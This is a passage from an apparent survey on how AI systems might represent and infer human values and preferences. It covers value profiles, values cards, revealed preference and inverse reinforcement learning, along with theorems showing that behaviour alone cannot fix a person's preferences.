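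Clifford and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones based on cases where they had failed. The majority vote then matched 64.6% of human picks, and the language model matched 65.5%. The two agreed 78% of the time. Another remedy is to fix the method of combination in advance. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), for example, a language model judges two answers on one criterion at a time, and a separate function combines the judgments.

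A formal rule for combining principles can be much longer than its English equivalent. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about single principles, needs at least 32,768 endpoints to implement the four-word rule "go with the majority" for 31 principles.

### Descriptions of one person

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, have a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a free-text profile of the values behind them. A second model uses the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much the profile improves these predictions, as a share of the improvement from giving the second model the original ratings:

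share preserved = (L₀ − L_profile) / (L₀ − L_ratings)

L is the average prediction error, measured so that confident mistakes count more, and L₀ is the error when predictions use no information about the person. If L₀ were 1.00, L_ratings 0.90 and L_profile 0.92, the profile would preserve 80% of the usable information.

On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, the best profiles preserved over 70% of the improvement. They also predicted ratings better than demographics did, except for political opinions, where party affiliation was very informative. But 70% of a small improvement is still small, and some of the profiles may describe a type of person more than an individual, because for political opinions and toxicity, assigning each person one of eight ready-made profiles worked about as well as writing a new profile for each.

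Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct their own descriptions. A language model lists reasons for choosing each of many options and condenses them into ten dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The method then uses a person's choices to estimate how much weight she gives each dimension. The dimensions have English names, but the method adds up their weighted scores, so it avoids the ambiguity that Clifford and colleagues found in lists.

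In two experiments with about 450 participants each, people made 20 choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. Using the named dimensions, the method predicted held-out choices 7 to 8 percentage points better than with ten random dimensions. Other participants saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could keep or remove each inference. For moral dilemmas, this feedback improved predictions by another 4.5 points. For films it made no reliable difference (−0.7 points), yet participants clearly preferred the summaries based on their feedback. People can therefore endorse a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better than the one they rejected. (When they could instead choose a level from "skip" to "love", predictions about films did improve, by 2.6 points.)

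### The case against free text

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that free text is the wrong format for values. They divide ways of representing values into three classes, and the table shows how each might record Miriam's honesty.

| Class | A possible record |
|---|---|
| Preference orderings | Miriam ranks telling a friend the truth above flattering him |
| Values as text | "Miriam values honesty" |
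| Thick models of value | What Miriam looks for when she tries to be honest, and how this connects with other things she cares about |

They reject preference orderings because an ordering doesn't separate values from impulses or addictions and doesn't include a person's reasons. Text can include reasons, but it can also include anything else.

Their main example is an AI system instructed to be helpful. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving them would help her pass, refusing would help her learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers would do some of each. The instruction doesn't determine which to do, so the system has to fall back on patterns from its training and may decide the next case differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports actual disagreements of this kind. Five language models judged whether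 answers complied with the rules of a constitution, and for many rules at least one model disagreed with the rest in some cases.

The example concerns an instruction, but "Miriam wants to help her students" has the same three readings. With a description, though, an observer can watch what Miriam does when a student asks for the answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that principles cannot determine their own interpretation, and proposes a similar remedy for instructions, which is to add human decisions about particular cases, much as courts rely on precedent. For a description of Miriam, this would mean keeping some of her choices alongside the text. Sorensen and colleagues' results support the idea, since the original ratings were more informative than the profiles.

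Edelman and colleagues also object that slogans can be mistaken for values. Someone who writes "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police" may be showing which political side she is on, or summarising a considered view about children or public safety. A system that accepts any text can't tell which she is doing. They argue that even if it asked her, it couldn't recognise an adequate answer without an account of what a value is. And if the system suggests wording, she may accept it only because it sounds good.

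This last argument is too strong if the aim is to predict choices, because an observer can check any description, however loose, against choices it wasn't based on. It is more convincing if the aim is to help. "Alice likes vegetables" may predict Alice's meals perfectly even if she eats them only for her health. Someone has to decide that an adequate description would mention that reason.

Edelman and colleagues therefore call for something like a grammar of values, which would constrain the form of a value but leave open which values people have. They suggest four kinds of constraint. A grammar could limit what values are about, for instance by excluding "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means. It could require a connection with real practices or moral situations. It could require a value to serve some basic function, such as being useful from many points of view. Or it could allow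 a new value only if it improves on an old one, as when "respect for the person I'm talking to" explains when to put honesty before tact.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) surveyed papers on aligning AI models with values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values". Only 3% used what the survey calls thick descriptions, which draw on how people live out their values in context.

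### Values as what a person attends to

The most developed such grammar is in Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. Suppose Miriam is choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend. She checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because intimacy is part of what she cares about in friendship.

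Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "attentional policies" for the things a person pays attention to when making a choice. A policy is constitutive if the person regards paying attention to that thing as part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice, and write each value on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of policies.

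The format distinguishes between values that a single word would group together. Three of the example cards could all go under "honesty". Someone with the first card looks for limits in her evidence and for the line between fact and speculation. Someone with the second looks for precise phrasing and for chances to let the other person share what he knows. Someone with the third notices whether her words feel true to her, and speaks up even when it is hard. If a friend showed them his bad first novel, the first might say that she is no judge of fiction, the second might ask what he was aiming for, and the third might tell him that it left her cold.

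To write the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a certain kind of choice. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked what good thing the rule protected. If she got stuck, it asked for a story from her own life or about someone she admired. It then checked that her criteria weren't merely instrumental and drafted a card, which she could edit until she was satisfied.

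Cards can also be linked when one value is wiser than another in a given context, meaning that a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it with something else she cares about. To collect these links, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people moving from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. The links form a "moral graph", and each holds for one context, such as advising someone in distress. The links in the study came from majority votes, but the definition applies to one person, so a graph could also record how Miriam's own values have developed.

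The researchers tested the method on 500 people, representative of the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, a parent's about how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or someone's about what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 links.

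Of the participants, 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their value's place in the graph was fair. People whose first answers were ideological felt just as well represented as the rest, which suggests the interview can get past slogans without making people feel misunderstood.

But feeling represented is weak evidence that a card is accurate, as the experiment with films showed. GPT-4 drafted the cards, so participants may have accepted flattering suggestions, which is the danger Edelman and colleagues see in free text. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The study didn't test whether a card predicts its owner's choices.

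Participants saw a mixture of cards, some written for the question they had chosen and some for the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are so agreeable that they would suit almost any question, and so give little guidance on a particular one.

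The interviews also mix description with instruction. Participants drew on their own lives, but they were asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Klingefjord and colleagues note that the best values for an AI system may differ from those for a person in the same position. Miriam might want a friend to tell her frankly what he would do about a job offer, but want a chatbot only to lay out the options.

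### Whether descriptions need a grammar

Any grammar builds in a theory of value, including what to leave out. Ben's taste for tuna and Leo's craving for cigarettes would not appear on a values card, though they predict much of what the two men do. Values cards therefore can't replace a full description of preferences. They could help someone decide which of Leo's preferences to serve, if she accepts Taylor's view of what values are.

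In a table of principles for answering a girl who is considering an abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues classify "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule. The corresponding entry under values is about helping her find wiser, more experienced people who can give her perspective. A believer might object that he values obedience itself, whether or not it gives anyone perspective, in which case the grammar would have changed what he meant.

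Another grammar would change it differently. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes people by their scores on 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. In a 57-item questionnaire, 959 Americans rated how similar they were to the person described in each item, and the researchers scored each value relative to the participant's own average. Two people's scores are easy to compare, but the profile cannot record a value outside the 19, or the particular way Miriam is honest.

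Edelman and colleagues reply that learning preferences requires a theory of value anyway, because nobody can ask about every possible comparison. To find out whether Miriam has integrity, an observer has to know that choices between truth and kindness are relevant. This is a fair point, but a wrong theory does less damage if it only guides the observer's questions than if it also limits the answers the observer can record.

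A different reply is that capable language models may not need a grammar. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a text could just ask for what is "good" or "wise" and rely on the model to know what this means in each context. They say this could work, but nobody could then inspect the values the model was applying. There is some evidence that better models make better use of text. Given the same principles, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed picks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo matched only 39%. Sorensen and colleagues also found that larger models wrote more informative profiles. Clifford and colleagues compared models that are well behind today's best, which might disagree less.

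However, even a perfect reader can't recover what a text leaves out. If Ben's description doesn't weigh health against price, a model can fill the gap only with information about other people. If he is unusual, its mistakes will be hard to notice, because the text will seem to support them. A grammar could require the missing comparison. Values cards don't require it; they list what a person attends to, but not how much of one thing she would give up for another. The cards' attentional policies also need interpreting. One honesty card includes "opportunities to speak from the heart", and two readers could easily disagree about when one has come up, although Klingefjord and colleagues say that such policies are never ambiguous.

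Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. A direct test would be to write a free-text profile, a values card and a set of weighted dimensions for each of several hundred people, then see which best predicts choices that weren't used to write any of them. If the cards did worst, their defenders could reply that the cards leave out tastes and habits on purpose, so the test should also have a separate assistant act on each description and ask people some months later which assistant had helped them most.

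## From choices to preferences: models of belief, planning and error

An observer needs a choice model to infer Ben's preferences from his choices, however she writes those preferences down. A choice model is a rule for how his preferences lead to his choices. The simplest rule is that he always chooses what he likes best among the things he can afford.

### Revealed preference

In 1938, Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice. If Ben buys one bundle of goods when he could have afforded another, he has revealed a preference for the first. To be consistent, he must never buy the second when he could afford the first.

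Suppose Ben spends £10 on fish in each of two weeks, and the prices change in between. The table shows two possible records of his purchases.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per tin | Tuna £1, anchovies £2 | Tuna £2, anchovies £1 |
| Consistent record | 6 tuna, 2 anchovies | 2 tuna, 6 anchovies |
| Inconsistent record | 2 tuna, 4 anchovies | 4 tuna, 2 anchovies |

In the consistent record, each week's bundle would have cost £14 in the other week, more than Ben spent that week, so he never turned down a bundle he could afford. In the inconsistent record, each bundle would have cost only £8 in the other week. Both times, he turned down the other week's bundle even though he could have bought it and £2 worth of extra fish. No utility function that always increases with more fish fits those purchases.

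In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function that increases with every good can explain a finite list of purchases and prices if and only if the list contains no such circle. A circle is a chain of purchases in which Ben could have afforded the next bundle each time he bought one, and the first bundle when he bought the last. In at least one of these cases, he would have had money left over.

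For the consistent record, one such function is the smaller of T + 2A and 2T + A, where T and A are the numbers of tins of tuna and anchovies. Both of Ben's bundles score 10, and nothing else he could afford scores higher. The function T^0.37 + A^0.37 also fits. The first function ranks 12 tins of tuna above six of tuna with two of anchovies, and the second ranks them in reverse. If a record passes Afriat's test, at least one function fits it, and usually a great many do.

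Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman have objected that choices don't depend on preferences alone, and Hausman stressed the role of belief. Romeo takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he would rather die than live with her. A shopper who always mistook tuna for anchovies could pass Afriat's test every week, and an observer who relied on the test would infer the wrong preference.

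### Beliefs and utilities that predict the same choices

An observer could try to infer beliefs and utilities together. Savage showed in 1954 that a rich enough set of choices between acts determines both, but his proof assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state of the world. People often violate this assumption. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, and money may be worth more to someone who is ill.

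Suppose Miriam chooses between tickets that pay out if she has the flu next week and tickets that pay out if she doesn't. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last. A pound may still be worth more to her when she is ill than when she is well. Here are three descriptions of her.

| Her probability of being ill | Value of £1 when ill | Value of £1 when well |
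|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 8 | 1 |

In every row, probability times value makes a pound if she is ill worth twice as much to her now as a pound if she is well. Under all three descriptions, she takes £10 if ill over £15 if well, and £25 if well over £10 if ill, so no bet on her health can distinguish them. Giving her news doesn't help either, as long as she updates by Bayes' rule and the observer knows how informative the news is. After a test result that is three times as likely if she is getting the flu as if she isn't, a pound if ill is worth six times as much as a pound if well under all three descriptions.

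How to help Miriam depends on which description is correct. She may need reassurance about her health if it is the first, or sick pay if it is the third. To tell them apart, an observer has to assume something about how illness affects the value of money, or use evidence other than bets, such as Miriam's own estimate of how likely the flu is.

### Working backwards from a plan

Most choices are steps in a plan. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from these steps, and cognitive scientists call a closely related method Bayesian inverse planning. Steinhardt and Evans describe the Bayesian version roughly as follows.

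1. The observer describes the situation: the states a person can be in, the actions she can take, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.
2. She lists candidate reward functions and gives each a prior probability.
3. For each candidate r, she works out how good every action is, assuming that the person acts as well as possible afterwards:

   Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

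The sum runs over the possible next states, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ discounts the future.
4. She converts these values into choice probabilities, usually with the Luce rule.
5. She applies Bayes' rule, using the probability of every action she saw.

Suppose Ben is on a street with a butcher one step to his left and a fishmonger three steps to his right. The shop he wants is worth 1 to him and the other is worth 0. Each step lowers his utility by 0.1, he doesn't discount, β is 2, and the trip ends when he reaches a shop. The observer initially thinks Ben is equally likely to want fish or meat. Ben walks to the fishmonger.

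| Step | Probability if he wants fish | Probability if he wants meat | Observer's probability that he wants fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.83 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.40 | 76% |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.17 | 92% |

The second step is the weakest evidence because anyone who took it by mistake could still turn back. The third is the strongest because a meat lover who enters the fishmonger's can no longer get meat.

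The calculation relies on Ben planning well and knowing where the shops are. If the butcher's shop had closed and Ben knew it, we couldn't tell from his walk whether he prefers fish to meat.

### Agents who are mistaken or tempted

Evans and colleagues built a method for inferring the preferences of people who have false beliefs and who make plans they later abandon. They represent a person's beliefs as probabilities over states, which the person updates with Bayes' rule as they observe more. They model abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. This can reverse a preference as a reward gets close, as when someone decides on Monday not to smoke on Friday and then smokes on Friday.

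A person who discounts like this may or may not see it coming. The expected utility of an action at delay d is:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The two types differ in how they predict a′, their own next action. A naive agent assumes that her future self will weigh outcomes as she does now. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts that her future self will discount from the moment of that later choice.

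The test case is a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, which passes the farther donut branch, and ends up eating donuts instead. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she should have gone to the nearer branch. Beth takes a longer route to the café to avoid the branch that tempted Alice.

We can reproduce both with invented numbers. Suppose a donut is worth 10, the café is worth 25, and k = 1. The nearer donut branch is three steps from the start and the farther one is four. The café is six steps away by the direct route and eight by the detour. At the start, the café is worth 25/7, or about 3.6, and the nearer donut is worth 2.5, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the farther branch, a donut is worth 10 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only about 8.3, so she goes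 in. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she compares the detour, worth 25/9 or about 2.8, with the nearer donut, worth 2.5, and takes the detour.

Evans and colleagues infer preferences by applying Bayes' rule to models of the whole agent, including whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. From Alice's walk, they infer that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her walk is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

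In one example, a person makes three trips, eating at the donut shop twice and at the café once. She reaches the café by Beth's detour. A model without temptation infers that she prefers donuts, treats the detour as noise, and predicts her next choice only vaguely. The program of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

Three experiments compared the program's inferences with people's. In the first, 120 participants were told that the walker knew the area and had been to the café before. They rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, and gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 participants without this background wrote their own explanations. The program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route, and both favoured false beliefs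 and simple preferences over temptation. Temptation explains Alice's route only if the café's value falls in a narrow range, so this explanation is less probable before her route is observed.

In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three trips, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues count this as a majority that agrees with the program, but with a margin of error of seven points, it could easily be an even split. The result does show that participants weren't just counting visits, because then nearly everyone would have answered donuts. None of the experiments could show that the inferences were correct, because the walkers were imaginary. Evans and colleagues want future work to find a standard other than human judgment.

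### When the choice model is wrong

No choice model will be entirely right. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is how much damage a wrong model does.

Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways an observer can infer the wrong preferences from someone's choices. Suppose a man walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes he knew it was closed has to conclude that he wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A third person keeps forgetting her password, and an observer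 who has no model of forgetting may infer that she enjoys resetting it.

They also simulated a procrastinator, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. An observer who assumes noisy but otherwise optimal planning expects anyone who cares about the task to do it on day one. After six days of waiting, she is very confident that the procrastinator doesn't care. When the task gets done on day nine, she attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to her initial belief. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the procrastinator doesn't care.

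Predictive accuracy may not reveal that a model is wrong about someone's preferences. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply likes boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal could do better, but small mistakes about how she plans could bring its accuracy below 99%. A method that rewards accuracy would then choose the first model, which is wrong about what she wants.

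Because there is no independent record of real people's true preferences, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards and known biases, including optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and an illusion of control. A learner then inferred the rewards from their behaviour. When it modelled a systematically biased person as making only random errors, its estimate was sometimes less accurate than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. When it was given the type of bias but not its strength, it still did better than when it assumed random errors.

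They also found that bias can make preferences easier to infer. In one of their examples, a driver with good foresight merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, so her driving doesn't reveal her preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes speed. In small random environments, every bias except their version of loss aversion had some strength at which a learner with the correct model learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. This is encouraging only if the learner can get the model nearly right.

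### Which errors inference tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless. Let f be the choice model that the observer assumes and g the true one. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer sees g(R*), where R* is the true reward function, and settles on some R for which f(R) = g(R*). Her model f is robust to g if four conditions hold:

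- f and g differ;
- f could have produced any policy that g produces;
- when f is correct, it leads to a reward function equivalent to the true one;
- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the observer has seen enough behaviour to know the person's whole policy. Of the three common choice models in the table, the second is the planning version of the Luce rule, and in the third the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

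| Assumed model | True models for which the best policies still come out right | True models for which the whole ranking still comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal planning | None | None |
| Luce rule applied to Q (Boltzmann rationality) | Any in which the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only those that differ in β |
| Reward plus unpredictability (maximal causal entropy) | No simple description | Only those that differ in the size of the bonus |

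The middle row shows that an observer who uses the Luce rule can be quite wrong about the pattern of someone's mistakes and still learn what would be best for her, as long as the best action in each state is also the one she takes most often. Ben's occasional misreading of labels is therefore harmless, but the procrastinator fails this condition because she does the wrong thing on most days. Systematic biases tend to violate it too.

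None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, or to a wrong account of what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a later paper by Skalse and Abate, shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct result, although they had earlier supposed that it would presumably lead to one. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. This requires only that actions make some difference to what happens, and that the choice model ignores changes to the reward that cancel out under its own discount rate, as all three models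 do. The same holds for any error about what actions lead to, given the corresponding condition.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why. Ben can walk straight home, which is worth 0, or go by way of the shop. He slightly dislikes the detour, so the walk to the shop has a reward of −1 and the walk from there to his house has a reward of 0. He goes straight home. An observer who thinks he discounts by 0.9 per step can explain this equally well with rewards of 179 and −200 for the two walks, because 179 − 0.9 × 200 = −1. If Ben's true discount is 0.89, those rewards make the detour worth 179 − 0.89 × 200 = +1, and a machine that used them with his true discount would send him to the shop.

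The example needs absurd rewards, which is the theorem's main weakness as a guide to practice. One bad pair of reward functions, however unlikely, is enough to rule out a guarantee. An observer with a sensible prior would dismiss the idea that Ben gets 179 units of reward from walking to a shop he never visits. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, but the restriction must not exclude the truth. The simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that approximately correct models often help. The theorem shows that the success of these models depends on the prior as well as the choice model.

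A further theorem shows that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. For any continuous choice model, meaning one in which slightly different rewards never produce very different behaviour, two arbitrarily similar policies can come from reward functions that rank policies in almost opposite ways. The proof assumes that the candidates include every reward function of some given size. The simplest example is a person who is almost indifferent. If Miriam chooses tea 50.1% of the time, a tiny measurement error can reverse her inferred preference. Often little would be lost by serving her coffee, but the distance measure does not account for the strength of a preference, so it counts the reversal as a complete mistake. There is some justification for this, because someone who cares a great deal but chooses very erratically would behave in the same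 way.

### Knowing the bias and still not knowing the preference

The problems so far came from using the wrong model, but Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts. Their example is a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Before he buys, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once he has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he would rather go home.

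What he does depends on his type. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated one predicts that he wouldn't use it, so he doesn't buy it.

Even if an observer knows that he is naive and knows his discount function, his behaviour also fits a quite different reward function, with 1 for buying a membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for its benefits. On this second account, he likes buying memberships, dislikes exercising and gains nothing from it. Both accounts make buying worth 1 and exercising worth −1 at the moment of choice, so they predict the same behaviour, including the same frequency of mistakes. But they differ on what would be best for him if he didn't discount at all. On the first account, he should buy a membership and exercise (−1 − 16 + 30 = 13), while on the second he should buy one and go home.

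Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They assume that every sequence of actions ends after a limited number of steps, that the person is resolute, naive or sophisticated with Luce-rule noise, and that his actions affect which states he reaches. Let d(t) be the weight he gives to a reward t steps away. Then, unless d(1)/d(0) equals γ, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under ordinary discounting at rate γ. Even when they are equal, the problem still arises in some environments if his discounting departs from the ordinary kind at some later step that he could reach.

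This limits what Evans and colleagues' method can achieve. It can infer from the three trips that the café is probably the preferred place to eat, but that conclusion depends partly on the prior, which allowed utility only for eating at the restaurants. If the prior had also allowed a taste for long walks or for setting out towards cafés, her route alone couldn't have ruled these out.

### Learning how people err

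A machine could learn a person's biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

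One approach treats the choice model as an unknown function, or planner, that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. With no restriction on the planner, inferring the reward function is impossible, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner links the two. The approach therefore assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still doesn't identify the reward function, because someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its opposite. The approach therefore adds a further assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

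When the observer knows the rewards for some tasks, the method first trains a neural network planner to reproduce the person's behaviour on those tasks. It then freezes the planner and adjusts the rewards on the other tasks until the planner's output matches what she did there. When the observer knows none of the rewards, the method learns the planner and the rewards together while pulling the planner towards optimal behaviour.

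Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and its errors hurt the inferences more than learning helped. An exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption did better. This problem is partly technical, and better networks might remove it, but the method's assumptions are harder to avoid. Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different biases in different tasks. It's reasonable to assume the reward is known in advance for chess, where players usually want to win, but it's unclear whether how Miriam plans at chess reveals how she plans her career.

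The newest work estimates preferences and errors together, though in language models rather than people. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play games about contributing to a public good, preventing a shared loss and harvesting a common resource. Each player's utility has weights for its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Five further parameters describe how the player falls short of maximising that utility: how closely it follows its own valuations, how much it discounts future payoffs, how often it looks only one step ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. Bayes' rule gives probabilities for all the weights and parameters together, so a small contribution can count as evidence of selfishness, short-sightedness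 or both.

Language models are useful subjects because researchers can tell them which preferences to have. Abels and colleagues wrote 23 instructions with definite targets, such as caring only about the environment. The inferred weights broadly followed the targets, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games, but there were large exceptions. For example, players told to care only about the environment had an average inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in the shared-loss game and 0.42 in the resource game. They may not have followed the instruction in the resource game, or the method may have inferred their weights incorrectly. The instruction can't show which, because it doesn't measure the preferences the players acted on.

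The joint estimates predicted choices in new situations better than estimates that assumed optimal planning, and they carried over from one game to another reasonably well. Preferences inferred from separate one-off questions did worse. Without instructions, the models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally when answering those questions, but gave almost no weight to their partner's payoff when playing the games.

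Even so, Abels and colleagues say that fitting everything jointly doesn't show that there is only one way to separate preferences from decision-making. Their experiment was also easier than most real cases, because they told each player exactly how its partner would behave. If a player had been left to guess its partner's behaviour, a wrong guess could have been mistaken for a preference.

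## Why behaviour alone does not fix the description

Abels and colleagues could not rule out other ways of separating preferences from mistakes, and more data might not do so either. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that even his "easy goal inference problem" is wide open. In it, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Ben's table would cover every shelf he could ever stand in front of and every question anyone could ask him. The observer must find any reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

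The table predicts Ben perfectly, but a machine that copied it would take the wrong tin whenever he would. To do better than Ben, the machine needs a way to identify which entries are mistakes. Ordinary machine learning can't provide one, because it selects the model that predicts best, and nothing predicts better than the table. Christiano therefore considers the model of mistakes the main part of the problem.

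Christiano doubts that anyone could easily write a model of human error by hand. Most existing models treat a person as rational apart from some noise, whereas human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Asking what the brain optimises would probably yield the answer "reproductive success", which isn't what Ben wants at the fish shelf. He accepts that simple models of error can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

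### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a theorem that formalises this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the person's policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π.

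For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Even perfect knowledge of Ben's behaviour therefore excludes no reward function.

The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. The observer needs the probability of Ben's policy given each candidate reward function:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

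To calculate this, she needs P(p), her prior over planners, which she can't get from Ben's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

Some ambiguities in reward functions are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves Ben's ranking as it was, and an observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching an optimal planner in enough different environments. That won't help here, because an unrestricted planner can produce any behaviour in any environment. (The problem is hard enough when the observer knows the form of the choice model. For a person with two states and two actions, the count in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 11 unknown numbers for the discount factor, rewards and beliefs, and only two observed ones.)

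### Three degenerate descriptions of Ben

Suppose Ben picks tuna in a bright shop and anchovies in a dim one, though both shops sell both. Most people would say that he likes tuna and can't read the labels in the dim shop. That explanation pairs a set of preferences with a way of choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other kinds of pair, which they call degenerate, and each fits his behaviour just as well.

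| Description | Rewards, bright shop | Rewards, dim shop | Planner | What a helper should give him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Tuna 1, anchovies 0 | Tuna 1, anchovies 0 | Picks the higher reward, but mixes up the tins in dim light | Tuna in both shops |
| Indifferent | Both 0 | Both 0 | Takes tuna in the bright shop and anchovies in the dim one, whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Greedy | Tuna 1, anchovies 0 | Tuna 0, anchovies 1 | Picks the higher immediate reward | Tuna in the bright shop, anchovies in the dim one |
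| Greedy, both signs reversed | Tuna −1, anchovies 0 | Tuna 0, anchovies −1 | Picks the lower immediate reward | Anchovies in the bright shop, tuna in the dim one |

The greedy description gives Ben a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, so he never makes a mistake. If the reward for whatever he does is instead -1, and Ben always chooses the lowest reward, then everything he does is a mistake.

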